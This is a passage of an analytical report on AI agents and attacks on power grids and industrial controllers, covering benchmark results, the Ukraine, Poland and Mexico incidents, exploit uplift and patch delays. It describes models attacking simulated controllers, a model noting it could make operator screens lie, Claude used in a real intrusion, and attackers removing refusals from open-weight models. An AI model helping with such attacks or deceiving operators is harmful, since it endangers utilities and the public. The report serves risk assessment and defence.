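Most of the 16,980 tests that Frenos counted covered much less than a complete attack plan. Yeni Şafak breaks the total down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator. The success rates refer to the complete plans, which counted as successful if they would have reached the objective in the simulation.

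Frenos also distinguishes between coverage, the share of attack routes that a model found at least once, and consistency, the share of attempts that succeeded. An attacker who can check plans before using them may care more about coverage, because one good plan is enough. But checking a plan against a real substation is difficult, and the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Trying a flawed plan may also alert the operator. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial systems even when an attack fails.

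### Commands to a simulated substation

CritBench comes closer to the grid because its 81 tasks use substation protocols. Thirty tasks involve configuration files that describe a substation's devices and their connections, and another 30 involve recorded network traffic. In the other 21, the agent works with a live simulated intelligent electronic device (IED), for example to open a breaker or weaken a protection setting. A separate program checks the device's state, so the agent can't pass a state-changing task just by claiming to have opened a breaker.

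Keppler and colleagues report that the five models did well on file-based tasks but worse on live ones, especially those with several steps. Agents often found the right part of the device but tried to write to a read-only status value instead of the control that would change it. They also had trouble with the opening exchange and numeric codes in IEC 60870-5-104. Some weaker models kept repeating the same action after a tool returned unfamiliar data.

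Much of this weakness came from a lack of suitable tools. The table gives simple averages of the five models' scores, with GPT-5.1, the best model overall, shown separately:

| Type of task | Average without grid tools | Average with grid tools | GPT-5.1 without | GPT-5.1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 78% | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| Recorded traffic | 70% | 77% | 85% | 93% |
| Live device | 41% | 79% | 60% | 98% |

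Over all tasks, these scores average 65 per cent without the tools and 83 per cent with them. The paper's overall figures are lower, at 58.1 and 77.8 per cent, probably because they come from a different selection of runs. In both sets of figures, the tools add 18 to 20 percentage points.

GPT-5.1's 98 per cent suggests that sending valid commands to a substation device is no longer a serious obstacle for a model with the right tools, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.1. But the test has no electrical network behind the device, so when an agent opens a breaker, only a value in a database changes. No current moves to another line, no backup relay reacts and no operator closes the breaker again. The simulation also can't show how a manufacturer's own firmware would respond.

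### PLCBench

In PLCBench, the agent gets a controller's address and a goal, such as overfilling a tank. It has to use the controller's replies and the readings from the process to infer which protocol the controller uses, where the controller stores each value and how its program works.

Zhou and colleagues ran real control programs on controllers from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, while a computer simulated the equipment. The simulation sent sensor readings to the controller and changed the process according to the controller's outputs. The four simulated processes were a single tank, a heater, a system in which both level and temperature mattered, and a group of four connected tanks.

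The agent had one hour and up to 100 actions, and had to hold the process in the harmful state continuously for 30 seconds. The researchers first confirmed that each process stayed stable for an hour without interference, and that a prepared script could reach the goal. They then ran each of the five models three times on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs. A program checked for success using recorded data that the agent couldn't see.

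| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success | Combinations with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 (79%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 3 | 0 |

The models succeeded in 75 runs, or about 31 per cent, and GPT 5.5 accounted for half of those. Even GPT 5.5 succeeded all three times on only 9 of the 16 combinations.

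Many runs failed because the agent never learned to communicate with the controller. In 98 of the 240 runs, it didn't obtain a single valid reading, and all but two of those runs involved the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller. Agents found the Beckhoff controller's service every time but got a valid reading in only 12 of 60 runs. Once an agent could read data, it nearly always changed a value that affected the process. An attacker who could execute code on a controller might avoid this communication problem, but gaining code execution is probably harder.

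Another 62 runs failed after the agent had changed a relevant value. The controller kept trying to correct the process, and some processes had their own protection. In the heating task, for example, a safety trip started cooling if the temperature rose more than slightly above the target, so the agent had to keep the process in a narrow range. The task with four connected tanks was the hardest because filling one tank affected the others.

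| Process | Runs that changed a relevant value | Runs that briefly disturbed the process | Runs that held the harmful state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | 34 | 31 | 25 |
| Heater, and combined level and temperature | 70 | 65 | 39 |
| Four connected tanks | 33 | 19 | 11 |

Seeing more of what was happening inside the process helped agents hold it in the harmful state. After changing a relevant value, 64.0 per cent did so with more information, compared with 44.2 per cent with less. An attacker who can read a utility's SCADA displays would have similar feedback about the grid.

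Some attacks on the grid would not require holding a process steady. For example, a breaker opens in a fraction of a second and stays open until someone closes it. Damaging a transformer by overheating it is more like the heating task, because relays monitor the transformer and disconnect it if they detect a problem.

PLCBench may overstate the risk because the agents faced no firewalls and no staff who might notice odd readings. They also got instructions on how to test one change at a time. On the other hand, the rules banned them from stopping or reprogramming the controller, which a real attacker could try. The results are good evidence that a current model can turn network access into a physical effect on one process, but they don't show whether it could do the same to a system with thousands of devices.

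### Booz Allen's factory testbed

Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, tested whether agents could also cross the network to reach the equipment. Its testbed in Virginia imitated a factory and had hundreds of devices, including controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The office systems, the production equipment and the systems in between were in separate zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) gives 6 October as the publication date and reports that Booz Allen used two leading models but did not name them.

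The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer boundary. In another, an agent found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's safety zones and limits, and moved it.

The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to change the operators' screens but edited the wrong version. When it saw that nothing had changed, it found and edited the version in use. It also discovered that a single SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller it had identified. An attacker who took over this gateway could send commands to all of them without breaking into each one. If a utility's control centre connects to its substations through a similar gateway, dividing the network into zones offers much less protection than it appears to.

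Help Net Security reports that the model wrote that it could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. This would be dangerous on the grid because operators can't prevent a cascading outage if they don't know that lines are out. But the model never deceived a real operator. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that the model only inferred this ability.

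The testbed also contained a protective relay, the device most relevant to the grid, which kept trying to contact a missing partner on the network. A model identified the relay as safety-critical and worked out how an attacker might pose as the partner. Help Net Security describes this as a possible way to gain control and does not say that the model did it.

Several defences worked, at least for a while. Firewalls, network zones and security software slowed the models, blocked some of their actions or flagged them as suspicious. One controller initially refused a stop command. In another run, a local-control setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. Substation staff can use the same kind of protection. In other cases, the models found a way around the defences.

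InfoCom and Eurasia Review report that the models needed human approval before using an exploit as well as before taking physical actions. A real attacker could approve everything, so the results are still relevant. But the reviewers may have helped the models by rejecting commands that would have damaged equipment or raised an alarm. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and the testbed, and nobody has independently repeated the test.

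### Cooling Tower

AISI's seven-step Cooling Tower range went from unsolved to partly solved during the first half of 2026. The newest models that AISI had tested by February completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run completed three. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it either, but cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 also hadn't solved it that spring.

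Mythos Preview later solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Achieve Breakthroughs in Autonomous Cybersecurity Tasks*, a summary of press reports. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. A larger computing budget or an updated version might explain why the model succeeded after failing in April. In AISI's earlier tests on its ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved results by up to 59 per cent.

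Models have probably improved since then, so three successes in ten is a poor guide to what the best current model could do on Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI had estimated eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's newer models have also solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

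### From factory equipment to the grid

Attackers who reach industrial equipment often don't know how to damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) bases this conclusion on about forty incidents collected by Kaspersky, a security company. In one of the few that harmed machinery, an intruder at an Israeli food producer misused the controls of a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Cyberattacks with physical effects are rare, and Waterfall Security Solutions, another vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

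Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget that AI models can take in public technical drawings and process manuals, which would let less skilled attackers learn how a plant works. Dragos argues that attackers who study how plants control their processes are removing "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences. PLCBench gives some reason to doubt that lack of this knowledge is the last barrier, because agents still failed in 62 of the 137 runs where they had a description of the process and control of a relevant value.

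An attacker also has to know which lines matter and how heavily loaded they are at the time. In the example of the city with three lines, opening two of them causes a blackout when the city needs 180 megawatts. At night, when it might need only 90, the remaining line can carry the whole load. CritBench suggests that agents could learn a substation's layout from stolen configuration files, but those files don't show how power is flowing across the region.

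A large blackout would probably also require action at many places at once. If an agent had GPT 5.5's 79 per cent success rate on each of ten controllers, and the results were independent, it would succeed on all ten only about 10 per cent of the time. A patient attacker would have better odds, because it could prepare each device in advance, retry after failures and act only when everything was ready. The odds would be worse if a failed attempt alerted the utility, because staff could then disconnect remote access everywhere.

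Shared software and shared gateways also make the ten attempts less independent. Someone who controls a gateway like the one in Booz Allen's test can send commands to many controllers. A flaw in a shared library could let an attacker who can reach all the relays remove protection from many lines at once.

An agent that gains control of a utility's SCADA system, or of the relays at a substation that is an area's only supply, could realistically cause a local outage, because opening breakers takes valid commands, which the best model in CritBench could already send reliably. A cascading failure would also require the attacker to choose the right lines, act at the right time and get past backup protection and operators, and none of the five tests measures whether an agent can do that.

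## Whether attackers need memory-corruption exploits

Attackers have cut power and disabled grid equipment without any known memory-corruption exploit. In Ukraine and Poland, they used stolen passwords, default accounts and the equipment's normal commands. In 2026, attackers used AI to help write scripts for industrial controllers and to help locate a water utility's control interface, but neither case involved a newly discovered flaw. A memory-corruption exploit becomes more useful once a utility has blocked these easier methods, so for now it would mainly help a state attacking a well-defended target.

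### Why an attacker might not bother

If a relay doesn't check who is sending commands, an attacker who has reached the substation's network can open a breaker by sending the same MMS request as the operator. To use a memory-safety flaw instead, the attacker would have to find one in the relay's firmware, fit the exploit to the relay's memory, avoid destroying the relay during testing, and work out how to operate the breaker from inside the relay's software. Even if exploits took a hundredth of the work they do now, the attacker would still choose the valid command because it takes less.

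Robert M. Lee and Tim Conway make this argument from experience in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*. Lee, who now runs Dragos, and Conway, of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, both investigated the first cyberattack that caused a blackout. They call the ability to open breakers remotely a feature, not a vulnerability. They also cite a Dragos analysis in which 64 per cent of patches for industrial flaws didn't eliminate the risk, because the component was already insecure by design. Dragos sells network monitoring, an alternative to relying on patches, but the argument holds regardless, because fixing a parser doesn't stop a device from accepting commands from an unauthenticated sender.

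Many industrial devices are also easy to reach. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* lists several campaigns from 2026, including a July attack on 30 community water systems in Minnesota and attacks on fuel-tank gauges that were mostly open to the internet. Help Net Security reports that attackers took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days, and that nobody has publicly attributed the incident to AI. Even the models in Booz Allen's laboratory mostly used native protocols and default passwords.

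### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) traces the attack to emails with infected Office documents. Employees installed the malware themselves by following a prompt in the documents. The attackers then stole passwords and used them to enter the control network through VPNs (encrypted remote connections), which apparently required no second proof of identity.

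The attackers may have spent six months or more studying the companies' systems. On the day of the attack, they opened breakers through the operators' own control software. E-ISAC and SANS found no exploit code and concluded that the malware couldn't have caused the outage by itself. The malware gave the attackers access and slowed the recovery. Staff restored power manually within about six hours, but according to Lee and Conway, the companies went without automation for almost a year. Lee and Conway also helped write the 2016 E-ISAC and SANS analysis, so the two accounts aren't independent.

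A year later, on 17 December 2016, malware called CRASHOVERRIDE disrupted a single transmission substation in Kyiv. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes a part of the malware that uses IEC 60870-5-104. This part shuts down the legitimate program that controls the substation's remote terminal units (RTUs), which pass commands to the equipment, and takes that program's place. It sends the RTUs valid commands to open breakers, and they carry them out. Another part handles IEC 61850.

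Lee and Conway say the malware could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. It used standard protocols, so it wasn't tied to one manufacturer's equipment. Attackers had therefore automated part of a grid attack years before AI agents could help them.

### Poland in 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, calls the attacks purely destructive. Each farm had a combined firewall and VPN that was reachable from the internet and did not require a second login factor.

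The attackers erased the logs, so CERT Polska couldn't establish how they got in. They may have reused one password at many sites, a common practice in the industry. Some of the firewalls had also contained flaws that allowed code execution, so the attackers may have used an exploit at this stage, though not one against grid protocol software. Once inside, they mostly needed default passwords:

| Equipment | How the attackers got access | What they did |
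|---|---|---|
| Hitachi RTUs | Default account | Installed corrupted firmware, so the device kept restarting |
| Mikronika RTUs | Default administrator password | Deleted the device's files |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Built-in account with a default password | Deleted files the relay needed to run |
| Operators' display computers | Default password from installation | Ran data-destroying malware |
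| Moxa serial converters | Default password | Reset the device and locked staff out |

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hitachi Energy confirmed the default passwords and outdated firmware. According to Manufacturing Business Technology, CISA said in its summary of the attack that the problem of default passwords isn't limited to particular vendors.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska says the power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heating plant, security software halted the data-destroying malware after it had started on more than 100 computers.

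A second, smaller heating plant fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers moved from a wind farm into a private mobile network the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. There they found a WAGO controller belonging to the heating plant, logged in with its default password and used it to enter the plant's network. After a week of preparation, they put three Siemens controllers into stop mode and set passwords to lock out the staff. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

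The installer had changed the password on the wind farm's mobile router, and CERT Polska couldn't determine whether the attackers got in with the new password or by exploiting a flaw in the router.

AI seems to have contributed very little. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in the malware used against the manufacturer, because its style differed from the rest of the code and its comments made no sense. The function overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

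### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

AI played a larger part in a campaign disclosed in August 2026. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting a widely used family of controllers. The attackers found exposed controllers through internet scanning services. Their scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, used a freely available software library to communicate in Siemens's own protocol. The scripts let them read and change a controller's memory, configuration and control program. Energy was among the most targeted sectors.

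The agencies say AI dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but they give no measurements. They believe the attackers were studying their targets and refining their methods to prepare for later disruption. They describe no physical damage from the scripts.

The attackers also had known vulnerabilities to choose from, and some controllers had default or barely configured logins. 1898 & Co., a security consultancy, points out that the advisory names no new vulnerability and describes what attackers can now do rather than a defect in the product. AI mainly helped them turn public information and an existing library into customised tools, which doesn't require an agent that can corrupt memory.

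Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, drew a similar lesson in Infosecurity Magazine. He accepted that AI makes such scripts easier to write and modify, but thought the priority was to stop giving attackers a path to the controller. He is right about a controller exposed to the internet with a default password, because disconnecting it blocks the script whether a person or a model wrote it.

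### The Mexican water utility

The Mexican intrusion shows more clearly what AI can add once an attacker is inside a network. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help analyse the ones related to the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

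The attacker had already got into the utility's office network and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to industrial systems and identified it as a valuable target. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and used it in a large automated attempt to log in through the server's web page. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

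Claude did most of the technical work in the wider intrusion, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line, 49-module program that used publicly known techniques to explore networks and steal passwords. It also turned a basic tool for controlling infected computers into a polished one within two days. Dragos estimates that using Claude cut days or weeks of programming to hours.

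AI sped up this attacker's work and gave them a reason to look at industrial systems, but it provided no new way to attack them. Dragos says it hasn't seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it warns against hype even though it would profit from alarm. However, the attack was in January 2026, and models have become much better at writing exploits since then.

### What an exploit adds

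Basic precautions can stop attackers who rely on simple methods. In Poland, the attackers couldn't get into display computers whose passwords had been changed, so those computers survived. They also failed twice to log in to the second heating plant's firewall. In Mexico, Claude couldn't get past a password.

A memory-safety flaw might have let the attacker bypass each of these logins. A device has to read a message before it can check who sent it, so a flaw in the code that reads messages may be exploitable without a password. Exploiting one of the overflows Claroty found in libIEC61850 required no account. If utilities change their default passwords and adopt the authenticated versions of grid protocols, more attackers will need such flaws. An exploit still won't help an attacker who can't reach the device, for instance because a firewall blocks every message to it.

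Attackers may also get past a device's protections through a flaw that is easier to use than a memory error. Hitachi's RTUs had an optional check that would have rejected unsigned firmware, but none of the Polish farms where it was available had switched it on. According to CERT Polska, even if the check had been on, the attackers could have bypassed it through a known vulnerability.

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, combined exploits with ordinary commands. According to Dragos's CRASHOVERRIDE analysis, it used four previously unknown flaws to spread through Windows computers, then destroyed the centrifuges by using normal functions of Siemens equipment to run them at damaging speeds. Causing that damage required knowledge of the process as well as access to the computers.

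Memory-corruption exploits may also be harder to detect. An attacker who sends commands over the network creates traffic that a utility can monitor. The US agencies recommend looking for changes outside maintenance hours and for connections from unfamiliar computers. Code running inside a relay could open a breaker without a command crossing the network, then report false readings. But the message that delivers the exploit may look unusual, and a failed attempt may crash the relay.

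Valid commands can also escape notice. At the second Polish plant, staff first blamed the shutdown on maintenance contractors, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks. The AI-written Siemens scripts were hard to spot because they resembled monitoring tools.

A flaw in a shared library could affect products from many vendors at once. The advantage to an attacker is limited, because standard commands already work across vendors, and an exploit that runs code has to be adapted to each product's memory layout. Lee and Conway describe PIPEDREAM, an attack toolkit that can disrupt equipment in many industries through normal functions and widely used software. Investigators discovered it before anyone had used it. A shared flaw would help an attacker most where devices require authentication, or where the attacker only wants to crash many of them.

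The 2016 attackers tried to crash protective relays with a program aimed at a denial-of-service flaw, public since 2015, in Siemens SIPROTEC relays. Slowik (2018), who analysed the malware at Dragos, found that the attack failed because a programming mistake garbled the relays' network addresses. He describes the relay flaw by its effect, which doesn't establish that it was a memory error.

Dragos believes the attackers opened the breakers only as a first step and meant to cause physical damage after disabling the relays. If staff had restored the lines without working protection, a fault could have damaged equipment before anyone disconnected it. The attack is the best evidence that attackers on the grid would use a crash exploit if they had one. An AI agent with a relay to test on might well have caught the mistake. But the attackers did not need AI to find the flaw, and nine years later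 in Poland a default password was enough to disable relays.

### Uplift for novices, criminals and states

Uplift, the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and without it, depends on what the attacker lacks. The table's judgements are rough because none of these cases includes a comparison of the same attacker with and without AI.

| Attacker | Uplift from AI with simple methods | Uplift from AI-built memory exploits | What still holds the attacker back |
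|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Large | Small, mostly crashes of simple devices | Can't tell when the model is wrong |
| Criminal group | Moderate, mainly in office networks | Small | Easier ways to make money |
| State | Moderate, mainly in the number of sites | Potentially large against well-defended targets | Test equipment and fear of retaliation |

Novice attackers have the most to gain from AI agents because they often fail at basic programming. Help Net Security describes ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. It could spread through USB drives, but an error in its target check made it delete itself. Its support for industrial protocols was incomplete, and the function meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a file. A current model could probably fill in much of the protocol code, since GPT-5.1 with suitable tools passed nearly all of CritBench's live substation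 tasks.

A novice may struggle to write a memory-corruption exploit for a real controller, because they might believe wrong explanations of the kind experts had to correct in the WAGO experiment.

Organised criminals usually want money, and they can already extort a utility by locking its office computers. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that they have little interest in causing physical harm, which is bad for business. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports Forescout's view that exploiting a controller with AI is less attractive than easier alternatives, because its experiment required expertise and more than $500 in model use. The need for an expert and the lack of an obvious profit probably deter criminals more than the model fees do. That could change if criminals found that utilities would pay more to recover their relays than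 their files.

States already have experts, money and knowledge of industrial processes. Help Net Security describes fast16, sabotage software from 2005 whose developers understood nuclear weapons well enough to corrupt only particular simulations. A model adds little to what a state's best team can do at one site, but it could let that team prepare attacks on many more sites or adapt an exploit to relays from several vendors. States are also the most likely to want a week-long blackout badly enough to spend months on a target that has no default passwords. TechTarget suggests that fear of retaliation probably restrains them, but it restrains them less during a war.

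### Access to capable models

Providers can refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts and limit their strongest models to approved users. These safeguards didn't stop the attacker in Mexico, who used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Requests for help with simple methods are hard to block because they often look legitimate. A maintenance engineer may also want a script that reads values from a Siemens controller, or a summary of a gateway's manual. A request to turn a crash into code execution is easier to recognise, and OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in most of the ExploitGym runs that tested them.

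Safeguards therefore push attackers towards the methods that already work. They limit exploits more than those methods, especially exploits against hardened software, because only a few restricted models could reliably write them in researchers' May 2026 tests.

Open-weight models have no such control, because users can run them on their own hardware and remove any built-in refusals. Harrington says that larger attack groups are already building specialised models from them. In the Frenos test, the best open-weight model's 36.2 per cent success rate was far below that of the best commercial models, but attackers can easily make repeated attempts. If each attempt were independent, five would give the open-weight model an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one workable plan (1 − 0.638⁵). An expert might recognise a workable plan among the five, but a novice probably couldn't, so using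 the weaker model would disadvantage a novice more than an expert.

The gap is wider for exploits. Open-weight models did well at crashing APIOT's simple devices, but Kimi K2.6 never gained control of memory in ExploitBench. Repeating the attempt doesn't help if the model lacks the skill. For now, an attacker limited to open-weight models can probably cause crashes and produce working scripts, but not execute code on hardened software.

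Safeguards hold back novices most, because novices depend on whatever model is easiest to use. Criminals can switch to an open-weight model and accept lower quality. A state can run open-weight models privately, train its own, or try to get access to a commercial one under a false identity. If open-weight models reach the exploit-writing ability that Mythos Preview showed in May 2026, commercial safeguards will no longer keep that ability from anyone with enough computing power to run those models.

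## How long grid software stays unpatched

A fix for a grid protocol library can take months to be released and years to be installed on relays. In May 2026 the maintainer of libIEC61850 fixed four memory-safety flaws within a day of hearing about them, but the release containing the fixes came out 76 days later. Device manufacturers and utilities could begin their own work only after that. This delay supports the sixth premise, that fixes arrive too late to prevent an attack, although nobody has reported an attack that used these flaws.

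### From a report to a repaired relay

Someone who finds a flaw in a library normally reports it privately to the maintainer, who confirms it and fixes the source code. The maintainer later publishes a numbered release, and an agency such as CISA publishes an advisory explaining what the release fixes.

When a corrected version of a protocol library is released, every relay in the field still runs the old code. Each manufacturer has to find out which of its products contain the library, build new firmware with the corrected version, and check that the firmware still works with other companies' equipment. A utility then tests the firmware, because an update that makes a relay miss a fault could do more harm than the flaw. Finally, a crew installs it during a planned outage, or takes one of a line's two main relays out of service while the other protects the line.

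The trade magazine POWER estimates that substations and power plants take months or years to patch a flaw after it is discovered. It attributes the delay to planned outages, coordination with vendors and regulatory approval. Siemens strongly recommends that customers validate every security update before applying it and that trained staff supervise the installation.

The number of devices adds to the delay. Suppose a utility owns 400 affected relays and its crews can update four a week. The work takes 100 weeks, so the last relays stay vulnerable for almost two years after the firmware is ready.

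### The libIEC61850 timeline

The dates in the table come from *libIEC61850* (Agarwal, 2026), a notice that the finder of the four flaws posted to a public security mailing list.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Agarwal reported the flaws to the maintainer, MZ Automation | 0 |
| 8 May | Fixes for all four appeared in the public development code | 1 |
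| 9 June | The flaws got reserved CVE numbers, with no public details | 33 |
| 3 July | Agarwal told CISA and MZ Automation that he would publish demonstration code after the advisory | 57 |
| 23 July | MZ Automation released version 1.6.2, and CISA published its advisory | 77 |

All versions from 1.0.0 to 1.6.1 contain the flaws. The most serious is the heap overflow that allowed code execution on an unhardened laboratory build.

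AI helped find these flaws, though this isn't in the CVE records. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, Agarwal says that AI-assisted review found them within a week, in code that was unfamiliar at the start. Different models tried to refute each finding before a person reviewed it. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can find memory-safety flaws in a grid protocol library, but it is the finder's own account and leaves out how much of the work was human.

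The reports were also easy to act on because they explained the cause of each flaw, named the file and line, and described how to reproduce it. AI can just as easily produce reports that waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from above 15 per cent to below 5 per cent.

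Agarwal's dates don't show why the release took another 76 days. Version 1.6.2 contains several other security fixes, so MZ Automation may have wanted to finish and test all the fixes together.

Agarwal compares this case with another that CISA coordinated, involving DCMTK, an open source toolkit for medical images that many imaging systems contain. The AI-assisted review found five flaws in DCMTK, one of which let an outsider see which patients were due for a scan. The developers began publishing fixes on 12 May, and the advisory followed seven weeks later. None of the fixes had reached a numbered release by then, so the advisory could only refer hospitals to a snapshot of the source code.

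In both cases the maintainers started on the fixes within a day, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. Two cases from one finder are too few to show how long such delays usually last, but they are good evidence that faster discovery doesn't automatically speed up the rest of the process.

### What a public fix reveals

One added line fixes the invented parser by rejecting any name longer than 16 bytes. An attacker who compares the old and new code can see this check and infer that older versions accept names that are too long, while operators still have nothing to install.

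Attackers already study patches. Agarwal cites Ivanti, whose remote-access products many organisations use. In February 2025, Ivanti shipped what looked like a routine release. The security company Mandiant assessed that a group linked to China had probably studied it. The group was breaking into unpatched devices by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti published its advisory.

AI agents make this kind of study easier. In ExploitBench, even the weakest model triggered a few browser flaws when given the patches but no inputs that triggered the flaws. An agent could check every change to a public library as it appears and flag the ones that look like security fixes.

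The public fix for libIEC61850 may have saved an attacker little time, because the source code was already public and one AI-assisted search had found the flaws within a week. A fix helps an attacker more when a new search would probably miss the flaw.

Public development also helps manufacturers who follow it. A relay maker tracking the library's development code could have copied the four corrections into its own firmware from 8 May, without waiting for version 1.6.2. Agarwal suggests an interim advisory when a security fix has to appear in public before a release is ready. The advisory would name the component, the affected versions and the status of the fix. It would alert some attackers who hadn't noticed the change, but it would also let operators restrict access to their devices 11 weeks earlier. The benefit seems to outweigh the risk once the fix is public, because the attackers most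 able to exploit the flaw are also the most likely to be watching the code.

### More advisories for the same libraries

CISA published two rounds of advisories on MZ Automation's libraries in July:

| Advisory date (2026) | Library | Flaws | Main consequence | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | libIEC61850 | 4 | Crash, and code execution from one flaw in a laboratory | 1.6.2, released that day |
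| 23 July | lib60870 | At least 1 | Crash | 2.4.1 |
| 30 July | libIEC61850 | 8 | Crash | 1.6.2, already released |
| 30 July | lib60870 | 2 | Crash | 2.4.1, "when available" |

The second libIEC61850 advisory includes the flaw with mismatched lengths. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65421* (2026) credits another of the eight flaws to Arun Babu of India's Central Power Research Institute. Manufacturers that had already updated to version 1.6.2 did not need to do anything more about this group of flaws.

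Users of lib60870 were worse off, because a flaw in it was published and demonstrated when there was apparently no fixed release to install. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-16002* (2026), a copy of the record from 23 July, recommends version 2.4.1 or later. A week later, MITRE's *MZ Automation lib60870 Out-of-bounds Read* (2026) recommended the same version "when available", which suggests that it didn't yet exist. CISA's assessment in that record notes that a proof of concept existed and that an attacker could automate the attack. The flaw has a medium score of 6.5, and Viakoo reports that CISA knew of no public exploitation.

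It is unclear how long this lasted. OffSeq, a vulnerability-tracking site, showed no fixed version of lib60870 in a listing based on data from 29 October, but such listings are often wrong. vuln.today's *Libiec61850* still marks the flaws that Claroty found in 2022 as having no vendor patch, although MZ Automation fixed them that year. Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-66720* (2026) dates the second libIEC61850 advisory to 6 April instead of 30 July. Even the official record of the heap overflow, MITRE's *Stack-based Buffer Overflow in MZ Automation libIEC61850* (2026), has the wrong type of overflow in its title. Operators who need to know whether a fix exists should ask the maintainer or the device's manufacturer.

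Some flaws in libIEC61850 became public before the release of version 1.6.2, and others were recorded long after it. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in libIEC61850* (2026) described two on 18 June, five weeks before the release. One of them, a null-pointer crash, appears on vuln.today only under 16 October, as do five other flaws. Version 1.6.2 had fixed all six 85 days earlier. Five of the six cause denial of service, and one lets an outsider read leftover data from the server's memory. A utility that judged the release by the advisories published in July would have underestimated how much it fixed.

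In August, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warned of an out-of-bounds read with an exploit already public (*CVE-2026-18583*, 2026). Version 1.6.2 fixes that flaw too. vuln.today lists one heap overflow from August as unpatched, with a severity score of only 1.9 because the attacker must already have access to the machine.

The number of CVE records probably overstates the number of separate flaws, since two of the October records appear to describe the same errors as two from August. vuln.today lists 52 CVE numbers for the library, but a library that many people examine will have more of them than one that nobody checks.

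### Manufacturers, old products and missing vendors

A manufacturer can't simply copy the corrected library into every product. Fixed Intel's *ABB System 800xA, Symphony Plus IEC 61850* reproduces an ABB notice about a flaw in ABB's own IEC 61850 software, which CISA (2026) included in its bulletin of 30 April. The flaw affected the part that sends MMS requests. Some ABB products support both MMS and GOOSE, while others support only MMS, so ABB had to work out the effect on each product and tell customers that the flaw did not affect GOOSE.

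A single fix may also come in several packages. Siemens distributes two firmware modules for its SICAM grid equipment in four product packages, so a utility with several SICAM models has to match each model to its package before a crew can install anything.

The last steps of patching can take years. The SIPROTEC 5 that Claroty crashed used a SISCO library with a flaw that had been public for about seven years when the corrected firmware appeared. During that time, anyone could read about the flaw and look for devices that still contained it. An attacker with an AI agent could do this for many products at once.

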